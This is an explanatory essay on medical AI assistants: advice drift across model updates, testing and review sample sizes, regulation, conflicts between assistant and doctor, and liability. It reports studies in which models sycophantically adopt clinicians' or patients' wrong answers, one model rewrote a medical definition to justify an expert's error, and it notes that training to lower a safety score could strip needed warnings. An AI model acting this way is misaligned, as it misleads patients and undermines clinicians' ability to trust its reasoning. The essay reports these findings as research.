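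These people asked different questions each time, so the newer models may have faced harder ones. Each conversation also got the score of its worst message, so if newer models keep people talking for longer, they have more chances to produce a bad message, even if the average reply is no worse. The share fell again with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though this is based on few conversations. The study's stated conclusion is only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded.

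Advice can also become wrong by staying the same while medicine changes. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 4,290 scenarios based on changing guidelines. The models had difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations and often endorsed contradictory ones. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) gave models the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline, the old recommendation alone, or neither. A model given only the old recommendation is much like an assistant working from a plan nobody has updated.

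### The argument that clinicians anchor the advice

Defenders of clinician input argue that many independent doctors should be more stable than one model. A new version of the model changes the drafts in thousands of clinics overnight without changing what the doctors there know. If it starts telling patients with a cough to stop lisinopril, doctors in different clinics will each notice that this is wrong for particular patients. The shift would reach patients only if a large number of doctors made the same mistake at once.

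Each doctor also knows things about the patient that should affect the answer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their AI judge rate 5,657 conversations twice, the second time with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. With the profile, the judge changed about a quarter of its low-risk ratings to high-risk. In one of these conversations, ChatGPT had recommended heavy lifting to someone who had had surgery on the small intestine. This is good evidence that advice should depend on the individual, but the facts came from the user's own chat history, so a better assistant could have used them without a doctor.

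The argument that clinician input prevents drift is strongest when the clinician sets a number and fixed rules apply it. A new language model in UpDoc can't raise the maximum insulin dose a doctor has set, though it might still get a spoken blood sugar reading wrong.

Written instructions are less reliable, because they work only if the model follows them. In tests by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, GPT-4 followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March 2023 and 0.5% of the time in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the word inside them. That failure is harmless, and today's models follow instructions far better. But a doctor's note such as "keep taking the tablet unless she is breathless" is also an instruction, and a new version of the model may apply it differently even if the note hasn't changed.

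Companies can also train a model on doctors' corrections. This uses the experience of many clinicians but combines their separate judgements into a single update. If most doctors tell patients who develop a cough on lisinopril to switch tablets, the model will probably learn to recommend switching. A doctor who kept one patient on lisinopril because of her weak heart will have little influence on what it learns.

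### When clinicians drift too

The anchoring argument depends on doctors' judgements staying independent of the software. If doctors in different countries read drafts from the same model every day, their judgements may start to shift in the same direction, and automation bias makes this more likely.

Even a moderate common influence spoils the averaging. If *s* is the typical change in one doctor's behaviour, *n* the number of doctors and *ρ* the correlation between their changes, then

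typical change in the average = *s* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

With 1,000 doctors who each typically change by 5 points, the average moves by 0.16 points if *ρ* is zero. If *ρ* is 0.25, it moves by 2.5 points, and adding more doctors hardly reduces that.

The agreement rate may not reveal drift. Suppose that last year the assistant told 10% of patients with a cough to stop the tablet, and reviewers accepted 95% of its answers. This year it tells 20% to stop, and reviewers, who have seen hundreds of such drafts, still accept 95%. The clinic's monthly report shows the same agreement rate in both years, although the assistant's advice and the reviewers' standards have both changed.

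Some shifts of this kind are good. Doctors should change their views when guidelines change, and they can learn from software, as they seem to have done at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. A clinic that wants to stop harmful drift therefore can't simply hold its doctors to their old habits.

Many clinics now use AI software to draft visit notes, which a doctor signs. If an assistant later bases its answers on those notes, it treats the software's wording as the doctor's judgement. A doctor who wrongly records a cough as viral can mislead the assistant too. But if software wrote the note and the doctor signed it without much thought, no clinician really formed that opinion.

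Errors can also accumulate when software summarises earlier summaries. Liu and Liu cite a 2025 evaluation of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% and clinically significant omissions in 3.45%. If each new summary drew only on the one before and had a 3.45% chance of losing something important, about 30% of records would have lost something after ten rounds. In practice, doctors will restore some of the missing facts, and newer models probably omit fewer. A clinic can reduce the risk by marking which sentences a clinician wrote or specifically confirmed, and having the assistant treat the rest as unconfirmed.

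Reviewers can correct a model only if they can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, covering four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

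Critics replied that the study wasn't randomized and that the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so fatigue or haste might explain the drop. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the periods. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from judging a written reply. The result is a reason to test whether doctors who edit drafts are losing skill, but it doesn't show that they are.

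To test directly whether a clinician's instructions prevent drift, researchers could run the same cases through an assistant before and after an update, with and without those instructions, and compare how much the advice changed. They could also compare clinics that review drafts with clinics that don't. None of the studies above made either comparison, so the claim that clinicians prevent drift is still based mainly on reasoning rather than direct tests.

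### Rerunning the same cases

The most practical way to detect drift in the software is to rerun a set of test cases after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set covering the main tasks and past failures. The tests should run automatically whenever the model, the prompt, the search method or a major part of the documents changes. They should accept differences in wording but fail any answer that introduces a factual error, a weaker refusal or a similar fault.

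*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing two versions. Each version sorts a request *x* into an outcome *g*(*x*), such as answering, declining to answer or escalating to a human. The drift is then the probability that the outcomes differ:

*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)]

If 12 of 500 test cases get a different outcome, *D* is 2.4%, and somebody should read those 12, some of which may be improvements. But if the old version answers "keep taking the tablet" and the new one answers "stop taking it", the change doesn't count towards *D*, because both versions answered. *RADE* recommends also scoring the content of the answers and adding new cases to the fixed set.

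A clinic also needs to know how much a model's answers vary without an update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, and the two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between versions, 27% of answers changed, so most of that difference came from the update rather than from variation between runs. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends repeated runs for this reason, and suggests locking an evaluation to one model version.

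A clinic can't always keep the version it tested. Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in April 2026, but it was no longer available there by early August. They also found that the models behave differently in ChatGPT than through OpenAI's programming interface. ChatGPT asked the user for more information more often than the programming interface did with GPT-5.3, but less often with GPT-5.4. The medical content differed less than the style, but a clinic should still test the product its patients use.

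Fixed cases can't show whether the reviewers have drifted. To check for this, a clinic could mix last year's answers with this year's, remove the dates, and have clinicians rate them all. In the invented example above, reviewers accepted 95% of answers in both years. If this year's reviewers accept only 85% of last year's answers, their standards have changed. Someone then has to compare both sets of answers with current guidelines to find out which standard is better.

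The FDA has started to consider these problems, publishing a discussion paper in August 2026 on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that current quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but these devices may drift without a design change. The FDA's suggestions include repeating tests periodically and having clinicians review a sample of outputs. The agency also asks how manufacturers would detect and respond to updates to models they buy from other companies, for example through contracts or technical controls (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

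None of this is policy yet, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes one of the paper's ideas, which is to compare a device with a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician. This comparison could itself be vulnerable to drift, because clinicians who have worked with similar software for years may have drifted along with it.

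### How many cases reviewers need to check

Reviewing a sample of live cases can find problems that nobody thought to put in the test set, but small samples say little about rare errors. Suppose physicians review 250 renewals, the length of Doctronic's first phase if each patient makes one request, and find no serious errors. The highest error rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

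(1 − *p*)<sup>250</sup> = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 1.2%. That is the 95% upper bound, and it assumes that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only a third, as the physicians with the simulated inbox did, the bound rises to about 3.6%.

Detecting a change takes many more cases. Suppose the rate of serious errors doubles from 1% to 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of reviewed cases needed in each period is about

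*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

Doctronic plans to have physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals. At 10%, the software would have to process 23,000 renewals in each period, and the higher error rate would cause about 230 extra serious errors in the second period before anyone had good evidence of a change. At 5%, the numbers double to 46,000 renewals and about 460 extra errors.

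Those totals also combine all the drugs. Spread evenly over the 192 drugs on Doctronic's list, 2,300 reviews come to about 12 per drug. If an update affected only one drug, the sample would almost certainly miss it.

Rerunning the same set of test cases after each update is much more efficient than reviewing live cases, because the old and new versions answer the same questions. If an update broke 1 case in 100 and repaired none, about 800 test cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The software can run them overnight, before any patient gets the new version. The result applies only to the kinds of case in the set, so a clinic still needs to review live cases, ideally with more of them involving risky drugs or coming from the weeks after an update.

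### Dated plans and changes approved in advance

A clinician's instructions need dates as well. An entry might read: "Keep taking lisinopril despite the dry cough. Dr Lee, 3 September 2026. Expires 3 December, or sooner if she has a new kidney test, a new medicine or a pregnancy." The software would check these conditions before using the instruction and escalate if any applied. But a clinic with thousands of plans will have some expiring every day, and a busy doctor may renew them all with one click. Showing the doctor what has changed since each plan began would make renewal more meaningful.

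Companies can also agree beforehand on how a product may change. When the FDA cleared UpDoc, it approved a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists changes the company may make later without a new clearance if they pass specified tests. The agency's summary mentions six categories but lists only five:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | Blood sugar target, number of readings in an average, maximum dose a clinician can set, what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar |
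| Insulin references | Newly approved insulins, dosing ranges from updated guidelines |
| Dosing features | Insulin doses for meals, doses that depend on the current reading |
| Interface | Spanish or Mandarin, new layouts |
| Ways of entering data | Apple HealthKit, new glucose sensors, voice commands |

UpDoc must rerun and pass all its automated tests after every change. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and clinical experts must review the changes. The company must also summarize the changes for users in the clinicians' portal and the patients' app. Patients using an ordinary chatbot rarely get such a notice.

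These controls make changes visible, but some of the permitted changes can still alter a patient's dose. The invented plan, for example, adds 2 units when average fasting blood sugar is above 130, and by default it averages the last three readings. If a patient's last five readings are 118, 122, 126, 131 and 139, the last three average 132, so her dose goes up. If the company changed the default to five readings, the average would be 127 and her dose would stay the same, although her doctor had not changed the plan. The FDA's summary doesn't specify whether new defaults would apply to plans already in use. A cautious company would keep the old default in those plans until the clinician accepted the new one.

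The list also doesn't mention replacing the language model that talks to the patient. The required tests check the dosing arithmetic, which was already the most stable part of the product. A new language model could get spoken readings wrong more often even if every dosing rule stayed the same. To catch that, UpDoc would need to test each new model, before switching to it, on a fixed set of recorded conversations that includes different accents, background noise and patients who correct themselves halfway through a number.

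## What the assistant should do when it disagrees with the doctor

Even an assistant whose advice never drifts will sometimes disagree with the doctor. The doctor may have made a mistake, or may have a good reason that isn't in the record, and the assistant often can't tell which from the data it has. In tests, language models often adopt the clinician's answer, even when they had already given the right one.

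### Five kinds of disagreement

The right response depends on why the two disagree.

| Cause | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor has information the assistant lacks | The doctor keeps the woman with the cough on lisinopril because of her weak heart, which isn't in the record | Keep to the plan and ask the clinic for the reason |
| The instruction is out of date | The plan is to continue the tablet, but her latest kidney test is poor | Stop relying on the instruction and get the clinic to review it |
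| The patient reports something new | She now gets breathless lying flat | Act on the symptom and send her for urgent care |
| Guidelines allow both answers | Two guidelines set different blood pressure targets | Follow the doctor's choice, and explain the alternative if she asks |
| The doctor or the note is wrong | The note blames a virus and overlooks the lisinopril | Tell her what may be wrong and have a clinician look again |

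If an instruction is out of date or the patient has a new symptom, the assistant's main job is to tell the clinic, because the doctor would probably change the plan after finding out. Neither situation means that the doctor made a mistake.

The first and last rows are harder to tell apart because the instruction conflicts with the record in both. Xie and colleagues give the example of a patient with diabetes whose glucose monitor data seem to show a need for more insulin. The endocrinologist advises against it because the patient has recently had episodes of low blood sugar that are missing from the data. An assistant could interpret the data correctly and still recommend a dangerous dose.

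### Ibuprofen for a man who takes apixaban

Suppose a 70-year-old man goes home on a Friday evening after minor hand surgery. His discharge instructions recommend ibuprofen every six hours for pain. His record lists apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting), which he takes because an irregular heartbeat puts him at risk of a stroke. He asks the assistant when to take the first ibuprofen tablet.

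Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining and makes it harder for blood to clot. Taking it with apixaban raises the risk of serious bleeding, so doctors usually prefer paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) for these patients. The instructions may come from a template that nobody checked against the patient's medicines. But the surgeon may have known about the apixaban and chosen a very short course of ibuprofen anyway, or the patient's cardiologist may have stopped the apixaban last month without anyone updating his medication list.

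The assistant should therefore start by asking him whether he still takes apixaban and whether anyone discussed it when recommending ibuprofen. Suppose he does still take it and nobody mentioned it. The assistant could then respond in five ways:

| Response | Harm if the assistant is right about the conflict | Harm if it is wrong | Delay | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction | He takes both drugs and may bleed | None | None | Severe loss if he learns that the assistant had his medicine list |
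| Stay silent about the ibuprofen | The same, because he follows the printed instructions | None | None | Much the same |
| State the conflict and contact the clinic | He may take several doses before anyone answers | Some worry, and an unnecessary call | Until the clinic replies | Good, if somebody replies |
| Advise him to hold the ibuprofen until someone answers | Little | More pain for a night or two, which paracetamol may ease | He waits for ibuprofen, but is protected at once | May raise some doubt about the surgeon |
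| Overrule the surgeon | Little, but nobody corrects the instructions | He loses a treatment the surgeon chose deliberately | None | Sets the assistant against the surgeon |

If the assistant contacts the clinic but doesn't advise him what to do tonight, he has to make the hardest decision himself, because his tablet is due now and the clinic may not reply until Monday. The best response combines the third and fourth rows. The assistant explains the conflict, advises him to hold off on the ibuprofen, and gets the question to a clinician. A pharmacist or an on-call doctor could probably answer it tonight.

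"Hold the drug" is dangerously vague here because he might stop the apixaban instead and have a stroke. The message needs to tell him to keep taking apixaban and to get emergency help if he vomits blood or passes black stools.

One can work out when holding a drug makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the instruction is a mistake, *B* the expected harm of following it if it is, and *C* the harm of waiting if it isn't. Waiting does less harm on average when

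*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 20 times *C* for the ibuprofen (an invented but plausible ratio), he should wait whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 5%. If the assistant were considering holding the apixaban, *C* would include the risk of a stroke and might be as large as *B*. The threshold would then be 50%, and the assistant can seldom be that confident of a mistake from a medicine list alone.

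Overruling a doctor also requires the assistant to find the right alternative, which is harder than noticing a problem. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* examined both abilities in Britain's health service. According to *MDIA* (2026), the software detected every clinical issue but completely resolved only 46.9%, mostly because it applied guidelines inflexibly without considering the patient's context. An assistant that detects problems more reliably than it resolves them should report them and leave the new prescription to a clinician.

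A warning can also fail because the patient doesn't notice it. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians examined ten answers in which GPT-5 had corrected a patient's false assumption. In three, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and the rest helped the patient do what they had asked about. If the assistant gives the man a full dosing schedule for ibuprofen and mentions apixaban at the end, he'll probably follow the schedule.

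Some safety scores may discourage the right warning. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades the severity of statements an assistant makes to patients. Telling someone not to combine two drugs gets a 4 if one of them is a high-alert medicine such as the anticoagulant warfarin. A correct warning against combining ibuprofen with apixaban, another anticoagulant, would probably get the same grade. Such a scale is useful for deciding which answers a clinician should check, but training a model only to lower its score could produce one that leaves out these warnings.

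### What models do when the doctor is wrong

A large study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 tested whether models notice false statements in clinical notes. Physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One recommendation was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it as ordinary guidance, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*. The researchers also tested health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians. Their basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect information, which patients don't usually ask for.

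Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the 20 models accepted about 32% of the false content overall. They accepted almost 47% when it was in a hospital note and 9% when it came from Reddit. The Reddit myths were different claims from those in the hospital notes, and some were probably easier to reject, so the source may not explain the whole gap.

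Results varied widely by model. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports an acceptance rate of 10.6% for GPT-4o and over 60% for several other models, including the small Gemma-3-4b-it. Some models trained for medicine also did much worse than GPT-4o. The study's average is therefore a poor guide to any one product, especially since GPT-4o is now several generations old.

In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when the same wrong diagnosis is attributed to different people. They gave seven models the findings from 1,035 cases over several turns and asked for a diagnosis. They then told each model that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong answer, and asked it to reconsider. Every model was less accurate when the wrong answer was attributed to clinicians than to neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage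 points, although neither group offered new medical evidence.

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) varied the clinician's seniority instead. They gave three models 308 exam-style questions, each with an answer from a medical student, resident, attending physician or specialist.

| Test | Model | Wrong answer from the more trusted source | Wrong answer from the less trusted source |
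|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians or neighbours | GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Clinicians or neighbours | MedGemma-27B | 30.9% | 1.2% |
| Clinicians or neighbours | Med42-70B | 33.1% | 2.3% |
| Specialist or medical student | GPT-4o | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| Specialist or medical student | Qwen3.7-plus | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| Specialist or medical student | Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.9% | 5.6% |

The first three rows show how often the model replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, as a share of all cases. The last three show how often it gave the clinician's wrong answer, including cases it might have got wrong anyway, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. The medical models, MedGemma and Med42, deferred to clinicians far more often than GPT-5-mini did.

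Claude Sonnet 5 is among the newest models in these studies, and companies have released stronger ones since. Fang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, which may have made it easier to sway. The danger of combining ibuprofen with an anticoagulant is also far better known than the answers to many exam questions, so a good current model would probably catch it more often than these rates suggest.

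*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of the man with the hand surgery. It tested how eight models explained real discharge notes to simulated patients. Only about 1 in 10,000 of GPT-5.5's statements counted as unsafe advice, but the main results cover errors the model introduced, not harmful advice it repeated from the note. The prompt also included an instruction not to change the patient's treatment plan. An assistant that faithfully explained how to take the ibuprofen could therefore do well on this test.

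Patients can sway models too. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients pressed a mistaken belief about their diagnosis over three turns. When the belief was close to the truth, nine models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. The two best, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 10.7% and 15.7%. If a patient insists that her doctor is wrong, the assistant may agree just because she insists, as it might have agreed with the doctor just because the doctor said so.

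### Why confidence is a poor alarm

An assistant that escalates only uncertain cases, as Amazon's does, won't catch a doctor's mistake if it has confidently adopted that mistake itself. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o rated its confidence after receiving an attending physician's opinion at an average of 89.3 out of 100 when it was wrong and 91.4 when it was right. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that a small DeepSeek model became more confident in wrong answers when a board-certified physician endorsed them.

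The model's explanation may not reveal the problem either. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a small Llama model that changed the definition of a telltale medical sign so that an expert's wrong answer looked correct. A patient who asked the model to explain its answer would have received a consistent but false explanation.

A clinician's reasons sway an assistant more than the clinician's rank does. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that its answer was wrong and gave it an alternative, sometimes with a supporting argument. Invented arguments for wrong answers led it to abandon a correct answer 31.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% when the message gave neither an argument nor the clinician's rank. Valid arguments led it to correct 93.5% of its own mistakes, compared with 19.6% without them. A surgeon who writes "I know he takes apixaban, two days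 only" therefore gives the assistant a useful reason. But the assistant can't verify that reason, and a plausible but mistaken one may also persuade it.

Giving the model independent evidence is a partial remedy. When three physicians unanimously named the same wrong answer, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer 22.0% of the time. Adding a sentence saying that the current guideline supported its original answer cut that to 0.7%. The model never checked whether such a guideline existed, so a false sentence might have worked as well. In a real product, ordinary software should look up the interaction in a maintained drug database and add the result to the model's input.

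Developers could also train a model to change its answer only when it gets new clinical evidence. This could prevent failures like one in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), where a model kept its correct answer about a child's kidney disease through two challenges, then gave it up when a "Chief of Medicine" threatened to report it for incompetence. But a doctor who has examined the patient often has evidence that isn't in the conversation. If the assistant treated that doctor's instruction as mere pressure, it would wrongly dismiss the doctor who is protecting a patient's weak heart.

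### Whom patients believe

KFF found that 41% of people who use AI for health information have uploaded items such as test results or doctors' notes. If the assistant disagrees with the doctor, most patients seem likely to side with the doctor. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* cites a growing body of research in which people tend to prefer and follow a human physician's advice. One proposed explanation is that people think algorithms are worse at accounting for what is unusual about them.

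Smaller studies also suggest that patients treat AI advice as a reason to ask more questions. In the focus groups for *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, only one participant would have accepted treatment based on an AI diagnosis that the physician doubted. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* surveyed roughly 110 men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer. None would have fully accepted an AI recommendation to start treatment, but most would have considered it and then asked a provider or done their own research.

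Whether people would seek a second opinion also depends on how serious the advice seems. In *But it sounded confident*, participants read chatbot advice for a range of medical scenarios, and the share who agreed that they would seek one ranged from 40.9% to 88.7% across scenarios.

Most of these answers are to hypothetical questions, so real behaviour may differ. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider because of AI advice. These patients may have gone against what a doctor would have told them. The man with the ibuprofen also has an easier choice than the prostate patients, because he can ignore his surgeon's advice by simply not taking it.

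The doctor may never hear that the assistant disagreed. Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* reports a survey of 1,000 patients and 1,000 providers. More than one in five patients had hidden their use of AI from a doctor, and nearly another quarter said they would. The most common reason was fear that the doctor would judge them, yet nearly four in five providers wanted patients to tell them. Zocdoc runs an appointment-booking service, so it has an interest in bringing patients to doctors, but the result fits what Adam Rodman, a physician in Boston, describes in the same article. His patients often attribute ideas from AI to something else because they worry he'll be offended.

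### Doctor first, patient first, or both

The assistant should defer to the treating clinician, who has examined the patient, can order tests and has to answer for the outcome. A frightened patient who gets opposite instructions from two sources may also follow neither. Bobby Mukkamala, president of the American Medical Association, tells PBS that he loves it when patients arrive with better questions after using AI, but that AI shouldn't replace medical care.

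The experiments by Zhu and colleagues provide a numerical argument for this position. A specialist's correct answer raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy by 8.8 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 5.9. If *q* is the share of cases in which the specialist is right, the advice helps on average when

8.8*q* > 5.9(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.40

Most specialists are surely right more than 40% of the time, so it makes sense to give their opinions weight. But this calculation treats every error as equally bad, and the man on apixaban could be harmed much more by one serious mistake than by several minor ones. An assistant that always deferred would also be useless as a check on the doctor.

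**One option is to tell the patient everything.** The record is part of the patient's care, and the man could find the same warning on the ibuprofen packet. If he had a serious bleed and then learned that the assistant had noticed the conflict but hidden it to protect the surgeon's reputation, he would be right to feel betrayed. The patient may also be the only person who can tell that the record is wrong. This argument is strong when there is a specific danger but weaker when two guidelines differ slightly, because a patient who hears about every difference may stop paying attention to the serious ones, or stop taking a medicine she needs.

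**The assistant can raise its disagreement with the clinic first, and tell the patient only when waiting is dangerous.** The clinic can then explain or correct its instruction, so the patient receives one clear answer. This works well for the woman on lisinopril if her only problem is a mild cough and her doctor can reply the next day. But a clinician has to be available, and the assistant has to recognise when the patient can't wait. A product like ChatGPT can't write to the clinic's record, so the patient has to pass on the message.

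The third position seems the best general rule for a clinic-run assistant. With a consumer assistant, escalating first usually means telling the patient first, so the warning has to be short and include whom to call. Both kinds of assistant should warn the man with the ibuprofen immediately, because he is about to take the tablet.

### Writing the rule down

Some products already have rules for conflicts. Doctronic escalates conflicting information, and UpDoc locks when symptoms fall outside the plan. Both rules are easier to apply than a general instruction to use good judgement, because the software performs one task and has a defined way to stop.

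*MDIA* describes a rule requiring software to check each drug against the patient's condition before it writes or translates instructions, and to refuse or add a warning if the combination is dangerous. For example, the software would not translate advice to take loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, without a warning if the patient also had a fever, because the drug can be unsafe with some infections. An early version also refused harmless educational requests that mentioned drug names, so the developers limited the check to text that tells a patient what to take. The check would therefore cover the discharge instructions for the man on apixaban.

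Xie and colleagues propose sorting AI advice that patients bring to a clinic into four levels: routine counselling, clinician review, same-day escalation and specialist input. A disagreement between two acceptable blood pressure targets could wait for an ordinary visit, while the ibuprofen question needs an answer the same day. They also want the clinician to see which model gave the advice, what data it used and how old the data were. If an assistant reports that a patient's blood pressure has worsened, the doctor needs to know whether the readings came from a cuff or were estimated by a watch. Nobody has yet tested whether this framework makes patients safer or how much work it would create.

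These proposals are based on the view that medicine is becoming a relationship between patient, doctor and AI. Patients now arrive with an interpretation that an assistant helped them form, so Xie and colleagues expect doctors to spend more time mediating between the evidence, the patient's wishes and the AI's account. They call this "negotiated authority". The doctor would still influence the decision, but by explaining why the AI's advice doesn't fit this patient rather than by relying on rank.

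This describes the choice between two reasonable blood pressure targets well, because the answer depends partly on what the patient values. It fits ibuprofen with apixaban less well, because the patient's preferences don't change the risk of bleeding and someone has to check the facts. Xie and colleagues point out that a patient may also consult several assistants and favour the most reassuring one. And the doctor can't negotiate with an assistant the patient hasn't mentioned. Rodman reports that in his research, patients trusted an AI chat system more when they understood that it was connected to their doctor. Such a connection would also let the doctor see the disagreement before the patient acted on it.

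## Who is responsible for harm after a disagreement

Suppose the man on apixaban takes the ibuprofen and ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach. He could sue the surgeon, the hospital or the company that made his assistant, but he would have to prove something different against each, and courts have decided very few cases like his. BMJ Future Health (2026) quotes Henrietta Hughes, England's patient safety commissioner, as saying there is "no clear consensus at present" about liability. The newsletter also cites a World Health Organization survey published in 2025, in which only 4 of 50 European member states had standards on who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Patients in the other countries can still sue, but under rules that lawmakers wrote for doctors and ordinary products.

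### The legal routes

| Route | Whom the patient sues | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The doctor or other clinician | The clinician owed the patient care, did less than a reasonably careful clinician would have done, and so caused the injury |
| Hospital liability | The hospital or clinic | An employee was negligent at work, or the hospital was careless in choosing, maintaining or supervising the assistant |
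| Product liability | The company that made the assistant | The assistant is a product, its design or warnings were defective, and the defect caused the injury |
| Ordinary negligence | The same company | The company didn't take reasonable care, and this caused the injury |

A malpractice claim requires much the same proof in the United States and Germany, but different people judge it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that American juries choose between the experts each side hires, while German courts rely heavily on an independent expert they appoint.

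In a product case, the patient may not have to prove that the company was careless. Under *strict liability*, the patient has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. To decide whether a design was defective, American courts commonly ask either whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits.

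A clinician's involvement can protect the company from liability. Under the *learned intermediary* rule, a drug maker that properly warns the prescribing doctor doesn't also have to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can pass the warning on. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that the rule may also protect a company whose software advises doctors. It doesn't protect a company whose assistant advises patients directly, because there is no doctor to pass the warning on.

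Contract terms usually serve as a defence for the company, and may disclaim medical advice, cap damages or send disputes to a private arbitrator. Meghan O'Connor, a health lawyer, says in MedCity News' *What Happens When Patients Trust AI Over Their Doctor?* that a disclaimer may fail if the company's marketing encouraged patients to treat its chatbot's answers as diagnostic guidance.

A patient can bring several of these claims at once. But *Explainability matters* (2025) points out that if a defect in the AI is too hard to prove, the patient may pursue the doctor because that is easier. The doctor may then pay damages for a fault in the software.

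### Whether an assistant is a product

AI companies argue in court that they provide a service rather than a product, which would usually mean that patients have to prove negligence. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for companies' defence lawyers, describes three ways in which American courts have decided whether software is a product. Some courts examine each feature separately and ask whether a parental control, for example, resembles part of a physical product. Others look at the whole app. A Florida federal court decided that the dating app Grindr was a product, partly because its makers had designed, mass-marketed and profited from it. A third group of courts allows claims about how software works but dismisses claims about what it expresses.

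Under the third approach, much would depend on how a complaint is worded. If an assistant wrongly told the woman with the cough to stop lisinopril and she complained that the statement was false, a court might treat that as a dispute about content. She would probably do better to complain that the assistant was designed to discuss stopping a heart medicine without first asking about heart disease.

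In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product in a defective design claim, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Senators Durbin and Hawley have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products nationally, but Lanphear thinks it is unlikely to pass.

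If courts decide that assistants are services, they will need a standard of care. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* says that malpractice standards don't apply to algorithms and that no court has yet defined a reasonable AI system. A court could compare the assistant with a careful doctor, with other assistants or with the leaflet in the medicine box, and that choice might determine whether an answer meets the standard.

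The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products, even when a company delivers them as a service, and bars companies from using contracts to waive their liability under it. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. In technically complex cases, a court may presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult for the patient. This should give patients less reason to sue the doctor merely because the software is hard to understand. But national courts haven't yet had to decide when medical advice is defective.

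American states are also suing under consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and is committed to working with states on AI policy. Florida alleged similar harm from medical advice when it sued on 1 June, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

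These suits are mainly about whether OpenAI misled the public and failed to protect children. A state could win by showing that the company advertised ChatGPT as safer than it was, and the court might then order changes. Such a ruling wouldn't decide whether OpenAI or a doctor should compensate a particular patient who got conflicting advice.

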